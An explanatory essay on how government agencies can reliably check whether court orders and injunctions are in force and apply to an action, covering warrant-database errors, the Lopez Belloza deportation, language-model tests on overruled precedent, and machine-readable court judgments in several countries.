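*Herring v. United States* (2009) involved a mistake by police staff. In 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, had a clerk ask neighboring Dale County whether Bennie Herring had any outstanding warrants. Dale County's computer showed one. The investigator arrested Herring and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his truck. Meanwhile, the Dale County clerk looked for the paper warrant and discovered that a court had recalled it five months earlier. She reported this within 15 minutes, but Herring was already under arrest.

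The Court again admitted the evidence, by five votes to four, because it saw the error as isolated negligence. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that police would have more reason to keep their databases accurate if courts excluded evidence obtained through database errors. Both decisions concerned only what evidence prosecutors could use at trial. Neither made a canceled warrant valid, so they give an agency little justification for relying on old data.

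The FBI runs the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database that police across the country use to share warrants and other records. Its rules require an officer to confirm a match, known as a "hit", before acting on it. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *24x7 Hit Confirmation Requirements* (2020), the officer's agency contacts the agency that entered the record. That agency confirms the person's identity and that the warrant is still valid, and decides whether to seek extradition. It must respond to urgent requests within ten minutes and routine ones within an hour, day or night.

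While officers wait for confirmation, the Illinois State Police allow them to detain someone at the scene on the basis of a hit alone, but not to make an arrest on that basis. Under Nlets' *Hit Confirmation Transactions (YQ/YR)*, the guide to the network that carries these messages, an agency can meet the ten-minute limit by giving a time when it will confirm the record. If a first request fails, the second also goes to the state's control office, and the third to the FBI.

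If police had followed this sequence in Herring's case, the clerk's search for the paper copy would have prevented the arrest. It might not have helped Evans, because the sheriff's office didn't know that the court had canceled his warrant. A clerk there who only reread the computer record would have confirmed the warrant. Confirmation works best when someone checks the original or asks the court. Police in Wilmington, North Carolina, give their records clerks round-the-clock access to original felony warrants for this purpose.

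The main burden of the rule is that every agency that enters these records needs someone available all night, though a small agency can arrange for another to answer its calls. The person at the roadside also has to wait while two offices exchange messages about a warrant that may not exist.

An agency would need to change the NCIC rule before using it for injunctions. Police confirm a record only when the computer finds one, because a hit would lead to an arrest. For an agency under an injunction, the dangerous results are a search that finds nothing and one that shows a stay that has ended. The benefits agency should therefore confirm an order's status before it lifts a hold on terminations. It can't call a court about every payment, but it should call about a hold that affects thousands of people.

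### How quickly a check goes out of date

The risk of relying on an old check depends on how often an order changes and how long ago the check took place. Suppose an order changes state at an average rate *r*, with changes equally likely at any time. Divide the time since the check, *t*, into *n* short intervals. The chance of a change in each interval is about *rt/n*, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−*rt*). The chance that at least one change has occurred since the check is therefore:

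1 − exp(−*rt*)

If an order changes once every 30 days on average, the chance that a check is out of date is 0.14 percent after an hour, 3.3 percent after a day and about 21 percent after a week. An agency that checks 1,000 such orders every midnight would have about 33 outdated records just before the next check, and about 16 on average over the day. With hourly checks, the average would be less than one.

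The formula overstates the risk for old checks because it counts any change, even if the order has since returned to its earlier state, as the SB4 injunction did. If an order switches back and forth between two states at the same rate, the chance that the stored state is wrong is (1 − exp(−2*rt*))/2. After 30 days that is 43 percent, compared with 63 percent from the simpler formula. For checks less than a day old, the two formulas give almost the same result.

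A bigger problem is that changes cluster. The Ohio injunction and the restraining order before it go through five changes in 37 weeks, but four fall between 5 June and 3 August. Suppose that on the day an appeals court is due to rule on a stay, the expected rate is one change every six hours. A check only an hour old then has a 15 percent chance of being out of date, about 110 times the chance on an ordinary day.

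Changes also cluster around government actions, because lawyers often rush to court when they learn that an agency is about to act. A detainee may have no order for months and then get one on the morning of his flight, as Melgar-Salmeron did. The average rate therefore understates the risk just before the agency acts. A system should check immediately before it acts and more often around scheduled hearings, with docket alerts to catch changes between checks. The formula also assumes that the source was complete and correct when the system checked it.

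### Overruled cases and what language models miss

Lawyers use commercial services called citators to check whether a case is still "good law". A citator tracks later decisions that mention the case and flags it if a court has overruled or criticized it. The best known are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. They are of limited use for an automated check of court orders because they mostly show whether a decision still holds as precedent, rather than whether an order is still in force.

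A precedent is a past decision that courts follow in other cases, while an order binds particular parties in one case. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled in *Aguilar v. Felton* that New York City could not send public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons, and an injunction then barred the city from doing so. By 1994 five justices had called for the Court to reconsider that decision. A citator could have warned lawyers that the precedent might be overruled, but the city still had to obey the injunction until 1997, when the Court overruled *Aguilar* and lifted the injunction at the city's request.

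The Free Law Project is building a free citator whose design makes a similar distinction. *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) separates "direct history", meaning rulings in the same chain of appeals, from later mentions in unrelated cases. An order's status depends on its direct history. Even a complete direct history may not be enough, because a one-line administrative stay can change an agency's duties without producing an opinion for a citator to analyze.

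Citators also make mistakes. In a 2018 comparison of 357 citations that at least one service had labeled negative, Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third, and Bloomberg Law's BCite missed or mislabeled over two-thirds. The researcher accepted any label that a reasonable expert might choose, so if "criticized" and "questioned" were both reasonable for a citation, neither counted as an error. LexisNexis (2026) reports from its own study that Shepard's and KeyCite identify reversed or overruled cases at nearly identical rates, though they could still miss different cases.

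Language models have had mixed results on this kind of work. In an early test, described in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*, Gao (2025) gave a range of models short excerpts from about 1,000 Supreme Court citations and asked whether the Court had overruled the earlier case. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than 90 percent of the overruled cases while keeping its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, above 80 percent. The published thresholds imply that between a fifth and a third of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

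*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on 236 examples in which the Supreme Court had explicitly overruled an earlier case. The models were given whole opinions, with a median length of 17,607 words. When asked which cases the Court had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer 73 percent of the time and GPT-5 71 percent. When given the name of the overruled case and asked to confirm that it had been overruled, GPT-5 was right 75 percent of the time but wrongly answered "false" in 55 examples. Gemini was right only 42 percent of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" in 131 examples.

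Gemini's "unknown" answers would be more useful in an agency than GPT-5's confident errors, since a person can follow up on an "unknown". But GPT-5 did better on modern opinions, scoring 82 percent on the first task for decisions since 1954, and the orders an agency has to track are all recent.

*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested 2025 models on 239 expert-labeled citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall score on five broad categories, at 79 percent, but found only 21 of the 30 cases that a later ruling had invalidated. Newer models may do better on all three tests. The results don't measure how well any model tracks injunctions, which depends more on having the latest ruling than on interpreting an opinion.

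In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied what happens when the latest ruling, or its equivalent, is missing from the record. They used internet technical standards, whose publisher records which standards have been replaced. They wrote answers that cited replaced standards and asked four models to check them. Each model saw summaries of the old and new standards, but no statement that one replaced the other. In some runs, it also saw a line from a status record. For 24 answers, the researchers had removed the replacement from that record, so the line listed the old standard as in force.

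| Model | Errors found from the texts alone (of 24) | Errors found with the incomplete record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

With a correct record, the four models found nearly every error, but a simple lookup without AI would have done the same. With an incomplete record, all four did worse than with no record. Warning the models that the record might have gaps helped Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude catch most of the errors that the incomplete record had made them miss, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer standard had only updated.

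The test was small and didn't use court orders, and the researchers can't explain why the models deferred to the record. But an agency could easily build the same setup. If its database lists the Ohio injunction as in force because nobody has entered the appeals court's stay, a model that sees this status may overlook the stay even when it is also given the appeals court's order. A model might also raise a false alarm by mistaking the August modification for a replacement of the whole injunction. A safer design would use ordinary software to look up recorded events and have the model read the court's papers without seeing the stored status. A lawyer would resolve any disagreement between the two.

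## Whether an order applies to a particular action

An agency that knows the Ohio injunction is in force still has to decide whether it covers the termination in question. To cover an action, an order must bind whoever is acting, protect the person affected, forbid or require the conduct, and apply at the time and place of the action.

An order covers an action only if all four elements match, so one false mismatch is enough to let a forbidden action go ahead. Suppose a program assesses each element correctly 98 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. When an order covers an action, the program gets all four elements right about 92 percent of the time (0.98⁴) and wrongly lets the action go ahead the other 8 percent. When an action falls outside the order on only one element, the program wrongly holds it about 2 percent of the time. A system should therefore require stronger evidence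 for a mismatch than for a match.

### What Rule 65(d) requires of the text

Under Rule 65(d)(1), an injunction must itself "state its terms specifically" and describe "in reasonable detail" the acts it covers. In *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974), the Supreme Court vacated an order that failed this test because it only referred officials to an earlier opinion condemning "the present Wisconsin scheme" for committing people to mental hospitals. A program could not have determined from those words which steps to stop, and the officials could not be sure either.

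The rule helps software because the description of the forbidden conduct should be in one document. But "reasonable detail" means enough detail for a person who knows the dispute. The rule does not require courts to list the protected people or their identification numbers, or to put an order's scope in data fields. An agency may also have to check a contract to learn whether the firm running its second copy of a program is one of the agents the injunction binds.

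Identifying whom an order protects became more important in June 2025, when the Supreme Court concluded in *Trump v. CASA* that federal courts probably cannot issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. An agency may now have to stop applying a policy to some people while still applying it to everyone else.

### The deportation of Any Lucia Lopez Belloza

On 20 November 2025, immigration officers at Boston's airport arrested Any Lucia Lopez Belloza, a 19-year-old Babson College student who was flying home to Texas. Her mother had brought her from Honduras when she was eight, and a removal order against her had been outstanding since 2017. Judge Stearns, who later took the case, sets out the undisputed timeline in *Memorandum and Order on Petitioner's Motion for Order to Show Cause* (2026).

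Her family hired a lawyer that day, but he did not file a habeas petition until 6 p.m. on 21 November, after ICE had flown her to Texas. She had landed there at 4:48 p.m. Boston time. The federal court in Massachusetts grants a temporary stay almost automatically when a detainee files, and by the government's count it had issued about 700 such stays. At 6:10 p.m. the emergency judge, Allison Burroughs, ordered that the government "will not remove the petitioner from the jurisdiction of the United States". The order also barred her transfer to a judicial district outside Massachusetts. Both bans were to last at least 72 hours from docketing, according to Habeas Dockets' *Lopez Belloza v. Hyde*.

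Six minutes later, a government lawyer e-mailed the order to an inbox monitored by ICE's Boston office. Richard St. Pierre, an officer who normally makes arrests, was covering the inbox because of a staff shortage. He looked up the case, saw that she was in Texas, and noted in ICE's database that a stay of removal had been filed. At 6:23 p.m. he told the lawyer that he had updated the database and that she was now in Texas. His sworn declaration accompanies the U.S. Attorney for the District of Massachusetts' *Respondents' Response to Petitioner's Motion for Order to Show Cause* (2026).

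The Boston office's procedure also required him to activate a "Z-Hold", a flag on the first page of a case record that shows officers the case needs further review before removal. If ICE had already scheduled the removal, he was supposed to send the order to the office in charge and confirm that it had canceled the trip. He did neither, because he believed the order did not apply to her outside Massachusetts. Her plane left Texas for Honduras at 10:35 the next morning, about 16 hours after his e-mail.

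| Match | Scope of the order | Facts on 22 November | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | ICE's acting director and Boston field office director, among others, with their employees | ICE put her on the plane | Yes |
| Person | The petitioner | The petitioner | Yes |
| Conduct | Removal from the United States, or transfer out of Massachusetts | Removal to Honduras | Yes |
| Place and time | Removal from anywhere in the country, for at least 72 hours | In Texas, about 16 hours into the ban | Yes |

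St. Pierre's only mistake was to apply the transfer ban's geographic limit to the whole order. The transfer ban came too late to keep her in Massachusetts, but the removal ban covered the entire country. Nobody doubted that the order existed or was genuine, since he had a copy from the government's lawyer and acknowledged it within seven minutes. A digital signature or a faster docket search would not have kept her off the plane.

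A Department of Homeland Security spokesperson later claimed in Boston 25 News' *Babson College student remains in Honduras, fearing federal government 'trap'* that the court issued the order after the student was "already removed". The sworn timeline contradicts this unless "removed" means her transfer to Texas.

Under the procedure, nothing stopped the removal until one officer decided that the order applied. A safer system would set a hold automatically when an order arrives and require a lawyer's approval to lift it. St. Pierre would then have had to explain his reasoning to a lawyer who could correct it, with a full night left before the removal. The flag may also be too weak. The government describes it as a notification to officers who review the record, so staff who board passengers from a list might never see it. The boarding system needs its own check for holds.

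Clearer drafting could have helped too. In *Ramirez Serrano v. Mason* (2026), the federal trial court in southern West Virginia barred officials from removing detainees from its district and, if they had already left, from taking them "to a geographically further location" or out of the country. An officer reading that could hardly conclude that the order stopped applying once detainees left the district, though he might still be unsure how to measure "further".

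### The rulings after the deportation

At a hearing on 13 January 2026, government lawyer Mark Sauter apologized for what he called "an inadvertent mistake by one individual" (Casey, 2026, *Trump is sorry for deporting college student who flew home*). The government also conceded that St. Pierre's belief was wrong in both law and practice.

Three days later, Stearns ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the habeas petition, because a detainee must file in the district where the government is holding her, and Lopez Belloza was in Texas when her lawyer filed in Boston. He recommended that the secretary of state give her a student visa and allowed 21 days for an answer. The State Department called the idea "unfeasible", according to The Star's *US judge orders Trump administration to facilitate deported college student's return* (2026). On 13 February, Stearns issued a civil contempt order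 giving the government 14 days to facilitate her return, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lopez Belloza v. Hyde* recounts.

The government arranged a flight but planned to detain her on arrival, and she refused to board because she feared a second deportation. On 6 March Stearns dismissed the case, reasoning that the government had complied by offering the flight and that she had given up his only remaining basis for jurisdiction by declining it. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard her appeal on 5 October. Villani (2026) reports in *Deported Mass. Student May Be Beyond 1st Circ.'s Reach* that the judges hinted they may be unable to revive the case because she is no longer in custody.

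St. Pierre's mistake resembles an argument that the government later won. The petitioner's location determined which court could hear her petition, but ICE had to obey the stay wherever she was, until a court lifted it or it expired. A language model that knew the rule about where detainees must file might make the same mistake and give a more sophisticated explanation for it. A system should send doubts about a court's jurisdiction to a lawyer and keep the hold in place.

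### A class that the database cannot identify

Software could have checked the facts in Lopez Belloza's case, because ICE's records showed who and where she was. But an order can depend on a fact that the agency has never recorded. Suppose the Ohio judge had protected only recipients who were late with their medical forms because they were in hospital. The agency's database records when each form arrived, but not why it was late. If 60 of the 1,000 Ohio recipients with late forms this month were in hospital, software could not identify them from that database.

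A rule-based flag can't test for this condition. It could hold all 1,000 terminations, which would protect the 60 but delay the 940 that the order allows. It could instead check for hospital bills paid by Medicare, the federal health insurance program. But people on disability benefits generally wait two years for Medicare, so the flag would miss many newer recipients.

A language model could identify from the order that the class depends on the reason for the delay. It could then search letters and call notes for evidence, and might find a letter in which a man wrote "they let me out on Tuesday", which a search for "hospital" would miss. It could not find a hospital stay that nobody had mentioned. If it treated the lack of evidence as proof that a recipient was outside the class, it would cut off people the judge meant to protect.

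The agency can hold all 1,000 terminations and ask each recipient why the form was late. A caseworker then has to decide what to do about people who don't reply, some of whom may still be in hospital. A lawyer has to decide whether a month in a rehabilitation clinic counts as a hospital stay, or ask the judge.

Real classes can be harder to identify. Mealey's *1st Circuit Terminates Appeal In Third-Country Noncitizen Removal Class Case* (2026) describes a class suing over removals to countries not named in their immigration proceedings, without a prior chance to apply for protection. In September 2026, a federal appeals court required officials to offer detainees "a meaningful opportunity to contest" deportation to countries where they have no ties, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump's third-country deportation policy*. A database could record that an officer handed a detainee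 a notice at 9 p.m., but that record could not establish that he had a meaningful opportunity if the notice was in a language he can't read and came hours before a flight.

### A name that matches the wrong person

A program that matches court orders to people by name can protect the wrong person. Suppose a judge forbids a benefits agency to cut off a woman called Maria Santos. The agency pays two million people, and 100 of them have that name. If the program puts a hold on the first match, it will probably protect the wrong woman. If it does, the woman named in the order will lose her payments, even though the agency's records show that the order has been dealt with.

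More identifying details would help, but court papers often leave them out. Rule 5.2, the federal privacy rule, generally limits birth dates in filings to the year and Social Security numbers to the last four digits. If the recipients' birth years are spread evenly over 60 years, each woman will share hers with an average of about 1.7 of the other 99. Matching on the last four digits instead reduces the expected number of false matches to about 0.01. The order may contain neither detail, so the program would need the complaint or the agency's litigation file.

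Searching for an exact name can also miss the right person, as could easily happen with Lopez Belloza. A letter on her behalf from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) spells her surname correctly in the text but as "Belloca" in two footnotes. Many search programs also ignore common English words, so they could drop her first name, Any.

A language model could handle such variants better than an exact search. It could also compare the records with details in the order, such as Maria Santos's city or the type of benefit she receives, and rank the candidates. But the ranking would still be a guess, and the model's fluent explanation could make a weak match look certain.

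While the agency is unsure which of the 100 women the order covers, it can hold all of their terminations, because a short delay does little harm. An employee should then confirm the right woman with the agency's lawyer and lift the hold for the other 99. If the order requires a payment, the agency can't safely pay all 100, so the employee has to identify the right woman before the deadline.

### Checking the facts and asking the judge

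Whether an order applies is arguably a legal judgment that nobody can verify, and Lopez Belloza's case partly supports this view. St. Pierre checked her location correctly but misread the order. Even an ordinary verb can have a disputed legal meaning. In the litigation over the flights to El Salvador, the government's *Emergency Motion to Stay* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "remove": taking people out of US territory and transferring custody of them. For the men on the planes, these happened hours apart. If a database had only one field for the time of removal, the system would apply one meaning without anyone having argued for it.

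A program can't certify what an order means, but much of deciding whether the order applies to an action is factual. An agency can check whether the woman on the passenger list is the petitioner, whether the plane is bound for another country and whether 72 hours have passed. Two employees with the same records should reach the same answers, and an auditor can check those answers later. The system should record these facts separately from the interpretation of the order, so that a lawyer can see which facts the decision depends on.

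A phone call to agency counsel can resolve many doubts about whether an order applies, though counsel can also misread an order. St. Pierre had told the government's lawyer that Lopez Belloza was in Texas, but in his declaration he does not mention asking whether the order still applied. When the order itself is unclear, the agency can file a motion to clarify, asking the issuing court to explain what the order requires. A motion to modify is a request to change the order.

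The Supreme Court has long expected parties who are unsure what an order requires to ask the court that issued it. *Regal Knitwear Co. v. NLRB* (1945) concerned an order that bound a company's "successors and assigns", so the question was whom the order covered. The Court thought judges would be unlikely to refuse clarification to parties who faced a concrete situation and were unsure of their duty. Four years later, in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.*, it held that a company that had relied on its own reading of an order, when it could have asked the trial court first, could be in civil contempt even if it had not meant to disobey.

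The government has used such a motion itself. In June 2025 the Supreme Court stayed an injunction in the third-country case, but the trial judge considered a later order enforcing it still in effect. The government asked the justices to clarify how far their stay reached. They replied in *Department of Homeland Security v. D. V. D.* that it covered the injunction in full, so the judge could not use the later order to enforce the injunction. The answer took nine days, which is quick for a court but would be far too slow if the flight were leaving the next morning.

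An agency that asks a court to clarify an order has to keep the hold in place while it waits for a ruling. If the order requires action by a deadline, the agency should ask early, because filing the motion does not extend the deadline. An agency can't ask a judge to settle every doubt, but courts often reuse the same text, as Massachusetts does for its emergency stays. One ruling on whether a stay still applies after a detainee is moved to another state could therefore guide officers in hundreds of cases.

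The judge may also decline to answer. Lopez Belloza's lawyers filed an emergency motion to clarify the order on 26 February 2026, the day before the government's deadline to facilitate her return. Judge Stearns denied it the next day and told them to refile in a court with jurisdiction over whoever had custody of her, although she was in Honduras and nobody was detaining her.

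## Court judgments that machines can read

A court publishes a machine-readable judgment with its parties, commands, dates and status in fields that software can process. The emergency order in Lopez Belloza's case contained two bans, and St. Pierre applied one ban's geographic limit to both. If the court had also issued each ban as a separate data record that included the territory it covered, ICE's software could have checked her flight to Honduras against the ban on removal.

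Some courts give each judgment a stable identifier, which helps a program find the right document. Others label the parts of a judgment so that a program can find the right paragraph. A program can act on a judgment without interpreting prose only if somebody has also encoded its commands, and few courts do that.

### The European Case Law Identifier

Courts in different European countries number their judgments in different ways, which makes it hard to find or cite a foreign one. The European Case Law Identifier (ECLI) is a voluntary common format. By 2019, 17 EU member states had used it in public databases, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Case Law Identifier (ECLI)* (2019).

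An ECLI has five parts, separated by colons. A citation guide from the New Zealand Law Foundation gives the example ECLI:EU:C:2018:12, which identifies the judgment in *European Commission v Hellenic Republic*. The parts give the format (ECLI), the jurisdiction (EU), the court (C, for the Court of Justice), and the judgment's year (2018) and serial number (12). The case number, C-363/16, is not part of the identifier, because one case can produce several decisions. American federal courts have no equivalent of the ECLI.

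An optional extension distinguishes versions of the same judgment. If the court corrected this one, it could label the new text ECLI:EU:C:2018:12(:T2). But under the standard, software that can't interpret the extension must ignore everything from the bracket onward, so it would treat the corrected and uncorrected texts as the same document.

The data that accompanies an ECLI can include the court, the date, the parties and links to earlier or later decisions. It has no field for a stay or a reversal. Courts may use the "ReplacedBy" field only when they give the same judgment a new identifier, though a programmer might assume that it lists the ruling that superseded the judgment.

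### Labels inside a judgment

Akoma Ntoso is an international format for laws, parliamentary records and judgments. It uses XML, a way of putting labels around pieces of text. *Akoma Ntoso Version 1.0* (Palmirani, Sperberg and colleagues, 2018) lists about 310 labels, including ones for a judge, a party, a lawyer and a docket number. Separate labels mark the background of a judgment, the judge's reasons and the decision.

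With an Akoma Ntoso version of the Ohio injunction, a program could skip 28 pages of reasoning and go straight to the decision. It could also distinguish the parties from people the judge merely mentioned. But the decision would still be in ordinary prose. The format's field for the result of a case, which takes values such as "deny", is no more useful to an agency than a docket entry reading "Motion granted".

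The format assigns labeling to editors, who may not be the judges who wrote the text. An editor could mislabel a summary of the plaintiffs' request as the decision, and a program would then extract commands that the judge had refused to give. Palmirani and colleagues advise anyone who doubts an electronic version to compare it with the official one.

### Child-support orders as data

American employers already carry out income-withholding orders from encoded data. These orders direct an employer to deduct the child support a parent owes from the parent's wages, and states can send them through a federal system called e-IWO. The record format is in an appendix to the Office of Child Support Services' *A Guide to an Employer's Role in the Child Support Program* (2021), and version 4.0 remains on the Administration for Children and Families' *e-IWO Record Layouts* (2024) page.

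Each record is a line of characters in which every position has a fixed meaning. Positions 7 to 9 contain the action: ORG for a new order, AMD for an amendment, TRM for a termination or LUM for a deduction from a lump sum. The record also includes the state's case number, the employer's tax number and the employee's name and Social Security number. Positions 449 to 459 give the amount of current child support, and position 460 gives the payment interval.

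Suppose a father has to pay $500 a month. The state sends an ORG record with 00000050000 in the amount field (the last two digits are cents) and M for monthly. If the amount rises to $600, the state sends an AMD record with the same case number and 00000060000. When the obligation ends, it sends a TRM record. The employer accepts or rejects each order in an acknowledgment it sends back.

Payroll software can check that these messages are consistent with each other. Dayforce's *E-IWO Feature Errors and Warnings*, a manual for one such product, describes one error for an amendment or termination with no matching active order, and another for an order sent as new that is already on file. These checks would help an agency too, because a stay with no matching injunction usually means an earlier message is missing.

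Format checks can't catch a value that is valid but wrong. If a clerk enters B, for biweekly, instead of M, for monthly, the employer will deduct $500 every two weeks, or $13,000 a year instead of $6,000. The payroll software will repeat the mistake until somebody complains.

The record is also a secondhand account of the judge's order. A state child-support agency can generally send a withholding order without asking the court again, and the field for the issuing tribunal contains only the name of a state, tribe or territory. The federal form's instructions, reprinted in the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *Income Withholding for Support*, require private senders to attach a copy of the underlying support order. An employer that gets an order from a state agency has to trust that the agency copied the judge's figures correctly.

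### An injunction as a record

Child support suits this treatment because every order requires the same act, and a few numbers describe it. Injunctions vary much more. Suppose a federal judge in Oregon issues this one against a loan agency:

> The Agency shall not withhold the tax refund of any Oregon borrower because of a missed loan payment, or under any substantially similar policy, without first giving the borrower reasonable notice. This order does not protect a borrower convicted of loan fraud. It takes effect at noon on 1 July 2026 and ends on 31 December 2026.

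A clerk could turn it into the following record.

| Field | Value | What the value leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Federal trial court in Oregon, with case and docket entry numbers | Nothing |
| Party bound | The loan agency | Employees, contractors and others whom Rule 65 binds once they have notice |
| People protected | Borrowers with an Oregon address | Borrowers who have moved away, if the judge meant to include them |
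| Forbidden act | Withholding a tax refund because of a missed payment | **Any "substantially similar" policy** |
| Condition that permits the act | Notice to the borrower beforehand | **How much notice is "reasonable"** |
| Exception | Borrowers convicted of loan fraud | Whether a conviction under appeal counts |
| Start | 1 July 2026, 12:00, Pacific time | Nothing |
| End | 31 December 2026 | The hour, and any later extension |
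| Status | Link to the court's current status page | Changes that the court has not yet posted |
| Signature | Court's digital signature on the text and the record together | Whether the record matches the text |

The two entries in bold lose the most meaning. An engineer who needs a number for "reasonable notice" might enter 14 days, and the software would then apply a deadline the judge never set. Fourteen days might be enough for most borrowers but too little for one in hospital. "Substantially similar" has no code. If the agency starts withholding refunds from borrowers who ignore a letter about a missed payment, a program that looks only for the code "missed payment" will let all of those cases through.

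The judge could avoid some of this by writing "21 days' notice". But some general words are useful, because if she listed only the exact policy in front of her, the agency could rename it and carry on. Making every order fully machine-readable would make some orders easier to evade.

A better record keeps the judge's own words in any field that requires judgment and flags the field for a lawyer. Software could still handle simple cases, such as holding the refund of an Oregon borrower who missed a payment and received no notice. It could send any case that depends on a flagged phrase to a lawyer.

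The record has a link instead of a status because the order's status can change after the judge signs. The signature has to cover the record as well as the text, because otherwise somebody could change the end date in the record and the signature would still pass the check.

### India's FASTER system

On 8 July 2021 India's Supreme Court granted bail to 13 prisoners in a jail in Agra. The jail released them 96 hours after the order, according to The Leaflet. Deccan Herald's *CJI launches FASTER to communicate SC's orders* reports that Chief Justice N. V. Ramana blamed the delay entirely on jail officials' wait for certified paper copies. The court took up the matter on its own initiative and launched FASTER (Fast and Secured Transmission of Electronic Records) in March 2022.

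FASTER sends electronic copies of bail orders, stays and other rulings to the jails, courts and officials who have to act on them. Designated Supreme Court officers sign the copies digitally, and the court adds an institutional signature, according to Indian Law Watch. The judges don't sign these copies. At launch, the network had 73 designated officers in the High Courts and 1,887 e-mail addresses (NDTV).

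The system carries documents, not encoded commands, so a jail employee still has to read each order. If the court later stays or changes a ruling, it sends another document through the same channel, and the employee has to work out which earlier order it affects.

In September 2021 the Supreme Court told state governments to provide adequate internet connections to jails that lacked them. Until they did, state officers were to pass the orders on (Lokmat Times), which again put an intermediary between the court and the jail. Officials also needed authority to act on an electronic copy. The Delhi High Court (2022) acknowledged in a circular that no rules for this existed yet, but directed everyone concerned to obey orders sent through FASTER anyway.

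Faster delivery doesn't help if the recipient rejects the order. A jail in Ghaziabad held a man for about four weeks after his release order because his papers left out the number of a subsection. Nobody doubted who he was or that he had bail. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the state of Uttar Pradesh to pay him 500,000 rupees. A program that required every field to match exactly would also have wrongly rejected his papers.

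### Brazil's SISBAJUD system

Brazilian judges use SISBAJUD to freeze money in bank accounts, usually so that a creditor can collect a debt. CNJ's *Regulamento do Sistema de Busca de Ativos do Poder Judiciário* (2025) requires courts to use it for orders to financial institutions about a person's data or assets, unless the system can't express the order, the order can't wait for an outage to end, or the case is urgent. An agency would need similar exceptions, or it might ignore a valid order that arrived on paper.

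A court registers the order in SISBAJUD, and the banks receive it as a record in a data file. They return a file of coded responses, which software checks for format errors (ANCORD, *FAQ SISBAJUD*, 2025). Because the banks act on the record rather than a signed judgment, they rely on the system to admit only people authorized to register orders. That safeguard can fail, as it did when someone used a stolen login to enter a false warrant in Brazil's warrant database.

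A judge who wants to release frozen money sends an unblocking order, and there are separate orders to transfer money or cancel an earlier request. If a bank finds only part of the money owed, SISBAJUD can automatically generate new orders to search for the rest, without a fresh request from the judge each time (CNJ, 2024). This helps a creditor whose debtor keeps an account nearly empty, but one wrong amount or taxpayer number can also produce a series of wrong freezes.

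Even a correct order can freeze too much money. Suppose a woman owes 10,000 reais and has that amount in each of three banks. If all three banks carry out the order in full, they will freeze 30,000 reais. Under Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure, the judge must cancel any excess within 24 hours of the banks' response, and the banks then have another 24 hours to release it.

Central systems also collect sensitive data in one place. In July 2025 intruders used SISBAJUD to obtain information linked to 11,003,398 keys for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. The data included names, taxpayer numbers and account numbers (Itabira Online). CNJ and the central bank reported that the intruders did not obtain passwords or balances, and neither reported any false freezing orders.

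### Alameda County's new court software

On 1 August 2016 the court in Alameda County, California, switched to Odyssey, case management software from Tyler Technologies. By November the county's public defender, Brendon Woods, had listed 26 cases in which he blamed the new system for violations of his clients' rights. Some clients had stayed in jail for days or weeks after they should have been released, according to KQED's *Alameda County Public Defender*. His office later counted 51 cases, including arrests on warrants that a judge had already cleared (KQED).

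Other records listed misdemeanors as felonies or labeled drug defendants as sex offenders. A union representative blamed many of the errors on a difficult user interface, according to the ABA Journal's *Courthouse software issues have led to wrongful arrests, public defender says*. Data entry was also slow, and seven months after the switch, more than 12,000 files lacked minute orders, other filings or transcripts (Techdirt's *Public Defenders Continue To Fight Back Against California's Broken Case Management Software*).

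Tyler replied that Alameda was not representative of its thousands of clients. The figures also came from an office that wanted the court to abandon the software, and without a count of errors under the old system, they can't show how much worse the new one was. But the individual harms were serious, and they show how a clerical error spreads once other offices act on court data. A wrong warrant status can reach every patrol car within minutes, while an error in a paper file can mislead the next person who opens it. An officer at the roadside sees only the status, without the file that might reveal the mistake.

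### Missing notifications in England and Wales

Common Platform, the digital case system for the criminal courts of England and Wales, notifies other agencies of court decisions. The National Audit Office found that the system failed to send 3,011 of these notifications between June 2021 and August 2022 because it could not cope with the volume. As a result, 35 people did not receive the electronic monitoring tags they should have had (Law Gazette).

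The system failed to deliver thousands of notifications, about 1 percent of the roughly 300,000 total, and 367 of these failures could have affected the outcome of a case, according to the IET's *Computer glitches left criminals without necessary electronic tags, report reveals*. Officials did not discover the problem until September 2022.

The e-IWO format partly guards against lost orders. Each batch ends with a count of its records, so a recipient who gets 49 records in a batch of 50 knows that one is missing. The employer's acknowledgment lets the state see which orders arrived. To catch the loss of a whole batch, a court could number its messages to each agency and send one every day, even if it had nothing to report. The agency would then call the court if a number or a day was missing.

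Court staff can also bypass a structured system by entering results as free text. Common Platform allowed this, and the government's *Crown Court Data Quality update* lists it among the reasons that statistics showed some closed cases as open and some open ones as closed. Banning free text would not necessarily help, because a clerk whose result isn't on the menu might choose the nearest wrong option. A safer design accepts the text but marks the result as incomplete until somebody reviews it.

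The court service for England and Wales now plans to make Common Platform the central hub for all magistrates' and Crown Court cases, according to HMCTS's *Leaving the legacy behind* (2026).

### Court data and a language model's reading

Until courts publish their commands as data, an agency can use a language model to extract them from written orders. This works with any court's orders and could begin today, but agencies using different models may end up with different versions of the same injunction. A court that publishes the record itself can first ask the judge what she meant, and every agency then receives the same version.

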